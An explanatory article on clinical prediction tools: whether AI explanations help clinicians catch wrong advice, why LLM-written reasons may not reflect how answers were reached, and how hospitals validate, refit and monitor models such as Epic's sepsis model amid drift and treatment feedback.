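In an extreme case, a patient's morning and afternoon creatinine are almost always the same, and the model uses only the afternoon value. A high afternoon value raises the predicted risk from 10% to 40%. If the software fills in missing values from all patients, it assigns all 30 percentage points to the afternoon value and none to the morning value. If it fills them in from similar patients, either value alone takes the predicted risk to 40%, because each predicts the other. Each then gets 15 points, even though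 the model never uses the morning value.

Refitting the model can have a similar effect. Suppose the developer's new version averages the two values. Its predictions will hardly change, but with missing values filled in from all patients, the attributions go from 30 and 0 to 15 and 15. A doctor who compared a patient's explanations before and after the update might think the afternoon result had become less worrying.

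A model built on longitudinal data may include today's creatinine, yesterday's, the weekly average and the trend, which all overlap. One total for all the creatinine features would be steadier than a separate figure for each. In the example, the total is 30 points each time. But a total would no longer show the doctor which measurement to check.

### What would count as helping

An explanation helps with verification if clinicians who see it reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones. Higher accuracy alone doesn't prove this. Suppose clinicians review 100 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong, and always reach the right decision when they reject a wrong recommendation (invented figures):

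| Effect of the explanation | Wrong recommendations rejected (of 20) | Right recommendations rejected (of 80) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation shown | 8 | 8 | 80 |
| Clinicians spot more errors | 12 | 8 | 84 |
| Clinicians become more suspicious of everything | 12 | 24 | 68 |
| Clinicians become more trusting of everything | 4 | 0 | 84 |

Accuracy rises to 84% whether clinicians spot more errors or just become more trusting, but in the second case they catch half as many errors as before. A hospital that measured only accuracy might adopt an explanation that was meant to help clinicians catch errors but led them to catch fewer.

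Most studies don't separate these effects. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 33 studies measured clinicians' trust or confidence, and 24 of them reported an improvement. Of 33 measurements of understanding, 25 showed an improvement. Only six studies tested safety experimentally, for example by including cases that the AI had got wrong. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

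Clinicians can also misjudge how well they understand AI output. One study in the review tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of output and found that their perceived understanding often differed from their actual understanding.

### Wrong advice on medical images

Wrong advice can mislead even experienced radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions they believed came from an AI and had them rate how suspicious mammograms looked. Of the 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. The radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 19.8% correctly and the most experienced 45.5%.

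The gap combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice, so it overstates the harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, also cautions that such evidence comes from single studies or limited designs, which can't establish how large or lasting the effect is. Still, if very experienced radiologists get more than half of these cases wrong, experience offers little protection.

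AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists in another study typically found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had failed to mark them. Eye tracking showed they also looked less closely at those cases. Explanations attached to alerts can't help when the AI gives no alert.

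*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of AI advice that comes with explanations. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease was the cause in each. Six of the cases came with an AI prediction. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

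Some of the predictions came from a deliberately biased model. The explanations revealed the bias by showing which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of highlights on low bone density in patients over 80, which is unrelated to why they couldn't breathe.

Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with the ordinary model and its explanations than without any aid. With the biased model it fell by 11.3 points, and explanations didn't significantly reduce this loss. This is strong evidence against relying on heatmaps as a safeguard, because the heatmaps showed signs of the bias. The clinicians may not have known that an X-ray model shouldn't depend on bone density, or they may have seen a highlighted rib as part of a highlighted chest.

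In most of the smaller imaging studies reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues, heatmaps gave clinicians little benefit beyond the prediction itself. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that influenced it. The 0.8-point gain from the map could easily be chance. In another, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with heatmaps while treating real patients and didn't change their diagnoses. When 28 clinicians received increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions, they understood less and their diagnostic performance got worse.

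The reviewers rated 31 of the 51 studies they reviewed as having a high risk of bias, partly because about two-thirds of the studies involved ten clinicians or fewer. Most of these results could change with a larger trial. The result from Jabbour and colleagues' study of 457 clinicians is much less likely to be due to chance.

### Wrong advice on risks and doses

Evidence from images may not apply to risk scores. A doctor can see at a glance that a heatmap has highlighted the wrong part of the body, but creatinine at the top of a list of factors behind a dialysis risk score always looks sensible, even if the model gives it twice the weight it should. Explanations of risk scores might therefore be even less useful for finding errors, but that needs to be tested separately.

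In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested 86 intensive-care doctors on written cases of sepsis. For each case, the doctors chose hourly doses of fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the inputs that most influenced them.

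The AI's advice shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 mL an hour from what doctors prescribed without it, and by 85 mL an hour when the advice came with an explanation. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount with or without the explanation. The doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at only about 2 out of 5, and their ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice.

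Some doctors objected that the variables listed in the explanation weren't physiologically plausible. An explanation should raise this kind of doubt when a model is wrong. But nobody knows the correct doses for these patients, so the study can measure only how much the advice influenced doctors, not whether they were right to follow it.

Nagendran and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers gave clinicians deliberately poor recommendations from a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs. Adding explanations didn't keep the clinicians from being misled.

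Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic test in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients and chose doses before and after seeing a recommendation. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, such as a large increase in a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

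The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They could clearly tell the two apart, but they would still have stopped about 44 safe recommendations along with about 63 unsafe ones. The unsafe doses were extreme, and the researchers had told the physicians that the system had not yet been tested on current patients, which probably made them more careful than they would be with an approved product.

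Four explanations accompanied every recommendation, including a list of influential inputs and the three training examples that had supposedly influenced the AI most. The study had no comparison group that saw no explanations, so it can't show whether they contributed to the 83%. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the 19 physicians with usable eye-tracking recordings. The physicians looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but almost all the extra attention went to the recommended dose. Each explanation received an average of 94 glances in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones, a difference the study was too small to distinguish from chance.

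The physicians probably noticed an extreme dose because they had just chosen a very different one themselves. If so, they would have had much more trouble noticing a dose that was wrong by 30%.

### Accepting at least 72% of the errors

Bergomi and colleagues studied a prediction closer to an ordinary risk score: whether a patient arriving at an Italian emergency department with COVID-19 needed admission. The inputs included age, other illnesses, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. Ten clinicians each reviewed ten patients. For each patient, they saw the prediction, a SHAP chart, a small decision tree and the output of a more readable model. The researchers had chosen the patients so that half the predictions were wrong.

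On average, the clinicians agreed with 86% of the 100 predictions, half of which were wrong. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted an average of at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%). The review by Ud Din and colleagues mistakenly reports the 86% average over all cases as the rate of agreement with the misclassified cases.

The figure needs some caution because a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had decided during the pandemic, and some of those decisions could reasonably have gone the other way. The clinicians also saw five correct predictions before they saw a wrong one. Since everyone saw explanations, the study can't show that the explanations caused the agreement, only that three of them side by side weren't enough to prevent it.

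Two of the ten clinicians thought aloud as they worked, and they spent about 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each decision tree. Most of the ten preferred SHAP or found it easiest to understand, which may be a drawback if an easy explanation leads to less checking. For 2 of the 50 patients, the decision tree gave a different answer from the model it was supposed to explain.

### Explanations of an insulin dose

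Explanations did better in the study by He and colleagues. Eight clinicians in China chose insulin doses for 40 patients with type 2 diabetes, first alone, then with an AI's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. A panel of three specialists provided the reference doses.

| Help available | Average difference from the panel's dose | Confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
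| None | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

Clinicians showed a statistically significant improvement when given a dose with an explanation rather than no help, and the less experienced clinicians accounted for most of it. The difference between a dose alone and a dose with an explanation was not significant. Each clinician also saw the same patients three times in the same sequence, at least a week apart, so practice may account for some of the gain.

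For ten further cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanations with false ones, made by shuffling the features and their contributions. The benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, particularly for junior doctors. So the clinicians read the explanations, and bad ones could mislead them. The experiment didn't test the opposite situation, a sound explanation with a dangerous dose.

The way the researchers improved their explanations raises another problem. After a panel of doctors reviewed early versions, the developers added constraints to make the explanations agree with medical knowledge. In one example, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been cut from 6 units to 3, and his glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. In the original explanation, this counted as a reason to give less insulin, which makes no medical sense. In the constrained version, it counted as a reason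 to give more.

But the constraints changed only the explanation, not the model that chose the dose. If the dosing model had treated the rise in glucose as a reason for less insulin, the corrected explanation would have hidden a dangerous fault. Experts judged 74.3% of the items in the final explanations fully correct, up from 52.5%. This percentage measures how well the explanations matched the experts' reasoning, so it could rise even as the explanations became less faithful to the model.

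### A risk that changes from visit to visit

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on longitudinal data. Their system, AICare, plots a patient's risk at every visit and lets the clinician overlay the history of any blood test. It also lists the most influential features, compares the patient with others and adds a summary written by a language model. Sixteen clinicians estimated either dialysis patients' risk of death within a year or the risk of premature birth in multiple pregnancies. Each assessed five patients with AICare and five without any AI.

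The clinicians were more confident with AICare and found the work less demanding. The researchers could compare accuracy for only eight of them, all from one kidney department. These eight were right about 72.5% of patients with AICare and 62.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). With AICare, accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among the five senior clinicians and fell from 73% to 60% among the three juniors, but these groups are too small for either change to be reliable.

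The model was right about eight of the ten kidney patients, so each clinician probably saw only about one wrong prediction while using AICare. That is too few to measure whether the explanations helped clinicians reject wrong predictions. The study also compared AICare with no AI, so even a clear gain could have come from the risk estimate rather than the explanation.

Screen recordings suggest that the senior clinicians checked more. They inspected individual points on the risk curve about twice per case, versus 0.6 times for the juniors, and more often compared a patient's history with the current results. For a program with a personal threshold, this sort of display could be useful even if the attributions are unstable, because it shows the doctor the earlier measurements.

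### Slowing the reader down or arguing both sides

The best results for safety come from explanations designed to make agreement harder. Both studies in the imaging review that found a safety benefit took this approach. One used "frictional" AI, which deliberately slows the user down, and the other used "judicial" explanations, which present contrasting arguments for the clinician to decide between. In one of these studies, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9% with example-based explanations.

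An ordinary attribution starts from the program's answer and lists what led to it. For the dialysis patient, a judicial display would show the rising creatinine as evidence for the alert and, say, a normal potassium and good urine output as evidence against it. The doctor could then weigh the two, including facts that might have carried little weight in the model.

A two-point gain in accuracy is modest and may not carry over from images to risk scores. Weighing two arguments also takes extra time, which a radiologist reading a scan can spare more easily than a nurse with a sepsis alert and several other patients.

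Explanations can also help clinicians accept good advice, which benefits patients when the program is usually right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports such a gain, but the study used only cases in which the advice was correct. A clinician who agreed with all of it would have scored perfectly, so the study can't show whether the explanations helped anyone spot mistakes.

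### Reasons written by a language model

A model's written reasons are easier to read than a chart, but they may have little to do with how it reached its answer. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six language models 150 questions from a medical licensing exam and asked each model to name the key clinical facts behind its answer. When they removed those facts one at a time and asked again, the answer changed only 23.3% of the time.

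One question described a newborn with facial abnormalities and a heart defect, and a model cited both in explaining its answer. The answer stayed the same when the researchers removed the facial abnormalities but changed when they removed the heart defect, so by this test only the heart defect had affected it.

The test is too strict to show that the other 76.7% of cited facts were irrelevant. If a patient has a fever, a cough and a shadow on a chest X-ray, a doctor would probably diagnose pneumonia even without the cough, but the cough is still a good reason for the diagnosis. This may be why the figure was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%), as easy questions tend to contain several clues that point to the same answer. None of the six models was among the leading ones, whose percentages may differ.

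Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. Different wording may explain some of the low overlap, but a clinician who saw only one model's list could easily assume it gave the only possible reasons for the diagnosis.

Many models write intermediate steps before they answer. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that developers shouldn't present these steps to users as an explanation. The steps can make the answer more accurate, but they aren't a reliable record of how the model produced it, and users often see only a summary. The steps also resemble a person thinking a problem through, which Lack and colleagues believe encourages people to defer to the model. The researchers didn't test their argument on clinicians.

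AICare uses a language model to turn the output of a separate risk model into a paragraph. A doctor can catch an invented number by comparing that paragraph with the risk curve and the list of features. Clinicians in the study found some of the text generic, and one chief physician called it "boilerplate".

A stated reason can be worth checking even if it didn't affect the system's answer. If the explanation cites a rise in creatinine from 110 to 210 but the laboratory record shows 110 both times, the doctor has found a mistake. If the record confirms the rise, the doctor knows that the patient's kidneys are getting worse, but not whether the patient's risk of dialysis is 40% or 15%.

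## Whether validation still holds after models and thresholds change

Someone has to follow many patients with a given set of results to find out whether 40% or 15% of them need dialysis. The answer applies to one version of a model and to patients from one period, and it is of little use for judging alerts unless the cutoff also stays the same. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated.

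### The Epic Sepsis Model from 2018 to 2026

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%).

They measured discrimination with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen stay with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Epic's model scored 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. At a cutoff of 6, it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but still missed 67% of sepsis cases. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, so one patient might have benefited from the alert for every 38 flagged stays.

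Epic had reported much better results. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used billing codes to define sepsis, which he considered imprecise.

A model's measured performance also depends a good deal on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of the model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts, with its output hidden from staff. They judged the same scores against three established definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94.

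Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In a 2026 study of four health systems, Wong and colleagues scored the same patients with both versions. The new version had a higher AUROC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At the same sensitivity, 7% to 14% of the stays flagged by the old version involved sepsis, about half the new version's share.

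Some of this accuracy may come from scores that arrive too late to be useful. A doctor who orders a lactate test often already suspects sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before that order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong and colleagues made a similar comparison and found a much smaller drop, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the second version of the Epic sepsis model and more than 100 still had the first. A nurse who hears that researchers have validated the model therefore needs to know which version her hospital runs and whether anyone has tested it there.

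### Four kinds of change

Drift is a change in patients, practice or data that alters a model's performance after deployment. A hospital can also change the system deliberately. Drift and deliberate changes have different effects, which different people are likely to notice.

| Change | Discrimination | Calibration | Number of alerts | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different patients | Can rise or fall | Worsens if the patients differ in ways the inputs don't capture | Usually changes | Ward staff, if the volume changes a lot |
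| New laboratory method or coding practice | Falls if an input disappears or becomes less informative | Usually worsens | Can jump or stop overnight | Laboratory or computing staff |
| Reset threshold | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes at once | The committee that reset it, and perhaps ward staff |
| Refitted model | Usually similar or better on recent records | Usually better on recent records | Often changes if the old cutoff stays | Anyone who runs both versions on the same patients |

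The Massachusetts results show that AUROC can depend heavily on the mix of patients. Under the most common research definition of sepsis, it was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In about two-thirds of visits, the emergency department sent the patient home. Very few of these patients had sepsis, and most were probably easy to distinguish from those who did. If a hospital stopped scoring them, its AUROC would fall even though the model had not changed.

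A new laboratory method can instead make every risk wrong while leaving the ranking of patients intact. Suppose a new analyser reads everyone's creatinine 10% too high, and a model adds twice the logarithm of creatinine to the log-odds (an invented weight). Everyone's log-odds go up by 2 × ln(1.1) = 0.19, so a risk of 10% becomes about 12%. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUROC doesn't change, but more patients cross the cutoff. If only one of the hospital's two laboratories buys the analyser, the ranking gets worse as well.

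After a threshold reset, such as the one in the ovarian screening trial in 2005, the published AUROC still applies, but the old figures for missed cases and false alarms don't.

A cutoff chosen before a model is refitted may not work afterward. In the four health systems, which had all refitted the same product, the cutoff that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's cutoff, it would have missed a much larger share of its sepsis cases than Emory did.

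An update can also improve average performance while harming a particular group. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated an update using the records of 78,475 emergency visits. Their model estimated, three hours after arrival, which patients would need admission. The update added laboratory results, which some patients did not have yet. For comparison, the researchers also refitted the model without new inputs. Each version flagged the 20% of patients with the highest estimated risk.

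Among patients who had no laboratory results and were later admitted, the ordinary refit flagged 18.8% and the update flagged 4.2%. The figures were 22.6% and 4.9% on records from a second hospital. Untested patients lost alerts because the alert list had a fixed length and tested patients with worrying results displaced them. The update still flagged more admitted patients overall, and its calibration looked better. A doctor with an untested patient would see nothing in the chart to explain why the alert had disappeared. Giving patients without laboratory results their own cutoff restored most or all of the lost alerts, with almost no downside.

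### Drift on the wards

COVID-19 abruptly changed the patients being assessed by the first version of Epic's sepsis model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared daily alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first case.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
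| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

If the share of patients setting off alerts had stayed the same, the smaller number of patients would have produced about 620 alerts a day. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but having fewer healthy patients can't by itself increase the total number of alerts. The extra alerts must have come from patients who were newly admitted or getting worse.

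The researchers did not measure accuracy, so many of these alerts may have been right. They note that even correct alerts could be unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures mainly for bacterial infections. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020. Staff would have had much more trouble noticing if the model had started to miss cases.

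A model's performance doesn't always drift over short periods. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC and a measure of precision each week from March to August 2024 and detected no decline. Staff couldn't see the scores, though, so the result doesn't rule out drift in a model that doctors act on.

### When a successful alert distorts the records

Suppose a model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of deterioration, so 40 of them would deteriorate without an alert. The hospital's cutoff is 25%, so all 100 set off an alert. Staff treat them and prevent half of the deteriorations. The records then show 20 deteriorations among the 100 patients.

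The data team sees a predicted risk of 40% and an observed rate of 20%, concludes that the model overestimates risk, and refits it to the new records without accounting for treatment. The refitted model predicts a 20% risk for the next 100 similar patients, which is below the cutoff, so no alert appears. They don't get the extra treatment, and 40 of them deteriorate.

| Period | Stated risk | Alert | Deteriorations per 100 patients |
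|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alert | None shown | No | 40 |
| Original model | 40% | Yes | 20 |
| After the first refit | 20% | No | 40 |
| After a second refit | 40% | Yes | 20 |

If the data team pools old and new records, the problem takes longer to appear. With one year of untreated patients and one year of treated patients, the refitted risk is 30% and the alerts continue. With one untreated year and four treated years, the refitted risk is (40 + 4 × 20) ÷ 5 = 24% and the alerts stop.

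An ordinary validation before the switch would not reveal the danger. On the latest records, the refitted model looks perfectly calibrated because 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk deteriorated. That figure is correct for patients who get the alert and the treatment, but the hospital is using it to decide who should get them. Using the pneumonia model to send patients with asthma home would be the same mistake.

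A prediction can also make itself come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers a machine for oxygenating the blood only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a stem-cell transplant recipient with failing lungs a 9% chance, so he doesn't get the machine. He dies, as do others like him, and when the model is refitted, it lowers the chance for such patients to 0%. The records would never show that some of them might have lived with the machine.

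A sepsis alert can make a model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues (2026) counted a patient as septic only if someone had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, and the patient may then count as a correct prediction. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new version of the model arrived, which reassured the researchers. All four sites had already used the old version's alerts, so the switch was less likely to change doctors' behaviour than introducing alerts for the first time.

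### How large the effect could be

Evidence on the size of the effect comes mainly from simulations. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate doctors acting on a model's predictions of death. The researchers varied how often doctors followed the predictions and how well treatment worked, then refitted the model to the altered records. With sensitivity held at 90%, the model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one refit.

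If its specificity had started at 80% (an invented figure), it would have fallen to between 73% and 49%. Among 1,000 survivors, false alarms would have risen from 200 to between about 270 and 510.

Models can also make one another less accurate. A death-prediction model built after a kidney-injury model was already in use lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When both ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A data team that tests one model at a time might never find the cause of these losses. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that the researchers recommended that developers simulate their plan for updates at each hospital, and that hospitals record when a prediction has influenced a decision.

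The results of these studies depend on what the researchers assumed about treatment. If treatment rarely works, or doctors mostly ignore the alerts, the records change little, so the feedback problem is worst for the alerts that help patients most.

### Refitting without losing the untreated risk

One remedy is to keep a hold-out set, a group of patients whose doctors don't see the score, and to refit the model only on their data. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* that hospitals will generally need such groups to keep updating models that affect treatment. Patients in the group can still have any treatment their doctor recommends.

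For the invented alert, estimating a 40% risk to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 flagged patients. If their doctors don't see the alert, about 37 patients will deteriorate instead of 18. It is hard to justify 18 or 19 avoidable deteriorations for a better estimate, though a hospital that didn't yet know whether the alert helped would have a stronger case for withholding it.

Each way of choosing the group has drawbacks. A random sample represents the patients well, but Chislett and colleagues assume nobody would ask the patients for consent, since refusals would bias the sample. Leaving out whole hospitals or districts makes care depend on where a patient lives. Volunteers consent, but they tend to differ from other patients. The researchers also think a serious enough risk of harm could rule out even a volunteer group.

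Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose correcting the figures instead of withholding the alert. Suppose the 100 flagged patients are among 1,000 in the hospital, and 30 of the other 900 also deteriorate. The records show 50 deteriorations instead of the 70 that would have occurred without the alert, so the alert has lowered the overall rate by 0.02. The correction is

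true share of correct alerts = observed share + reduction in the overall rate ÷ share of patients flagged

which here gives 0.20 + 0.02 ÷ 0.10 = 0.40. The same reasoning raises sensitivity from an apparent 40% (20 of 50) to its true value of 57% (40 of 70).

Nobody observes the deteriorations that treatment prevented, so the hospital has to estimate the 0.02 from how many patients received treatment before and after the alert began, and from how well the treatment works. If the hospital estimated that treatment had prevented 10 deteriorations instead of 20, the corrected share would be 30%. In the researchers' simulations, the method produced figures close to the true ones. Without it, once the chance of treatment had risen by 16 percentage points, sensitivity appeared about 40% lower than it was, and the share of correct alerts about 65% lower. But the method handles only one prediction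 per patient, so it wouldn't yet work for a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

Adding treatment to the model as another input is simpler but can make things worse. Doctors treat the sickest patients, so the model may learn that treatment is a sign of danger and raise the predicted risk of everyone who gets it. Balcarcel and colleagues prefer models that estimate a patient's risk under each treatment option. Such a model could estimate the invented patients' risk at 40% without treatment and 20% with it, and the hospital could keep applying its 25% cutoff to the risk without treatment. Building one requires data from randomised trials, or strong assumptions about why some patients were treated and others were not.

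### How a hospital can watch a model

Problems with the inputs can be found first, because checking them doesn't require waiting for outcomes. Each day, a program can compare every input's typical value and share of missing values with those from a reference period. If the median creatinine goes from 80 to 0.9 overnight, someone has probably switched from micromoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre. The 10% analyser error would be harder to distinguish from a week of sicker patients, but the laboratory could confirm it by testing stored samples on both machines.

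The next thing to watch is the number of alerts. A simple control chart takes the average monthly count and allows for chance variation of three times its square root either way. For an alert that fires 80 times a month, the limits are

80 ± 3 × √80 = 53 to 107

A count outside a control chart's limits is a reason to investigate. For an alert that fires four times a month, the lower limit would be −2, so a month with no alerts would not fall below it. Charts often add a second rule for eight counts in a row on the same side of the average. With that rule, a monthly chart would take eight months to show that a rare alert had stopped working.

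The total number of alerts can stay the same while the patients being flagged change. In the simulation by Siddappa and colleagues, every version flagged exactly 20% of patients, so a chart of all alerts would have been flat even as patients without laboratory results dropped off the list. A separate chart for those patients would have shown the change immediately.

A hospital can't check a model's calibration until it knows patients' outcomes. It may know within days whether a patient developed sepsis, but it must wait 30 days to judge a prediction of death within 30 days. If it includes patients admitted last week, some deaths will be missing and the model will appear to overestimate risk. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) suggests comparing each prediction with the patient's outcome when it becomes known, before using that outcome to update the model.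 This gives the hospital a running record of the model's accuracy.

A common summary is the number of observed events divided by the number expected. If 2,000 patients have an average stated risk of 3%, 60 events are expected, and if 75 occur, the ratio is 1.25. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction about one time in 20, so the hospital should investigate but shouldn't refit the model on that evidence alone.

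A small average calibration error can be misleading when a condition is rare. Dutta and colleagues treated the sepsis scores as percentages and reported an average calibration error of 0.05, or five percentage points. Only 2.9% of the visits involved sepsis, so a useless model that gave everyone a score of 0 would have had a lower error, about 0.03.

Small groups of patients are the hardest to monitor. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a group's risk is 25% higher than the model predicts, a hospital needs about 135 expected events. In the study of four health systems, the University of Michigan recorded 32 cases of sepsis among Asian patients in four months. At that rate, collecting 135 would take about 17 months, and the hospital might well have refitted the model by then. Hospitals can pool their results, but a fault in one hospital's refit may then not show in the average.

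Many hospitals probably do much less than this. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) states that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated. A study cited in *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) found that only about 9% of FDA-authorised AI models in health care had plans for surveillance after deployment.

### Alerts that broke without anyone noticing

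Even simple rules can fail for years. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) reviewed five years of alerts from 226 rules at a hospital in Oregon. One researcher examined a graph of each rule's activity and picked out 21 that looked odd. Four were malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations, and nine remained unexplained. Neither the hospital's analysts nor its clinicians had noticed any of the four malfunctions.

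- A reminder to give the influenza vaccine before discharge was silent for two whole seasons because staff had forgotten to switch it back on.
- An alert about enoxaparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, went from 60 to 100 firings a month to fewer than 10. It depended on a dummy entry in the drug list, and routine maintenance had put the real drug in its place.
- A reminder to measure the height of cancer patients, which affects chemotherapy doses, stopped when the hospital closed the department's entry in the computer system.
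- An alert about heart patients without a drug to prevent clots at least doubled after an edit that should have made it fire less often. Nobody could explain why.

A doctor could easily have checked any of these rules when it fired, but three of the four failures involved alerts that didn't appear.

The researchers then tried control charts on the 154 rules with a steady enough history. The charts caught 18 of the 19 oddities the researcher had seen among those rules, but also flagged 44 others. Most of the oddities weren't confirmed malfunctions either, so analysts using these charts would spend most of their time on false alarms. That may still be worthwhile, because one failure deprived patients of vaccine reminders for two winters.

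Kassakian and colleagues cite a survey in which 27 of 29 chief medical information officers said that malfunctions like the Oregon hospital's had occurred in their systems. The survey comes from *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016), which also found that malfunctions often last a long time and that alerts which fail to fire are particularly hard to detect. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found that the same causes recurred across organisations, including new codes, software upgrades and errors in moving rules from one computer system to another.

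A sepsis model with 66 inputs depends on many more codes and lists than a vaccine reminder does. Its failures may also be harder to notice, because the model can keep producing plausible scores after it loses an input, whereas a rule stops working when it loses its drug code.

### Who approves a change

In 2021 Petersen and colleagues set out the position of the American Medical Informatics Association in *Recommendations for the safe, effective use of adaptive CDS in the US healthcare system*. They define "adaptive CDS" as software that trains itself and changes its algorithm as new data arrive, which excludes a threshold that a committee resets by hand. They argued that managing such software required coordinated oversight that didn't yet exist. They called for openness about how developers train a model, and for testing and monitoring where clinicians use it.

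The FDA can now approve some changes to regulated devices in advance. Congress gave it explicit authority in December 2022 to authorise predetermined change control plans, and the agency finalised its guidance on plans for AI software two years later. A plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop, test and release them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

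A plan for a sepsis product might allow a yearly refit with the same inputs if the new version performs at least as well as the old one on recent patients. The refitted model that gave a 20% risk would pass this test because the recent records match its predictions. The plan would also have to specify how the manufacturer will account for patients whom doctors treated because of the alert.

These plans cover a manufacturer's changes to an authorised device. They don't apply when a hospital committee moves a cutoff within the settings the product allows, and software outside device regulation doesn't need a plan. The hospital has to do its own revalidation for those changes. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals validate the sepsis model locally.

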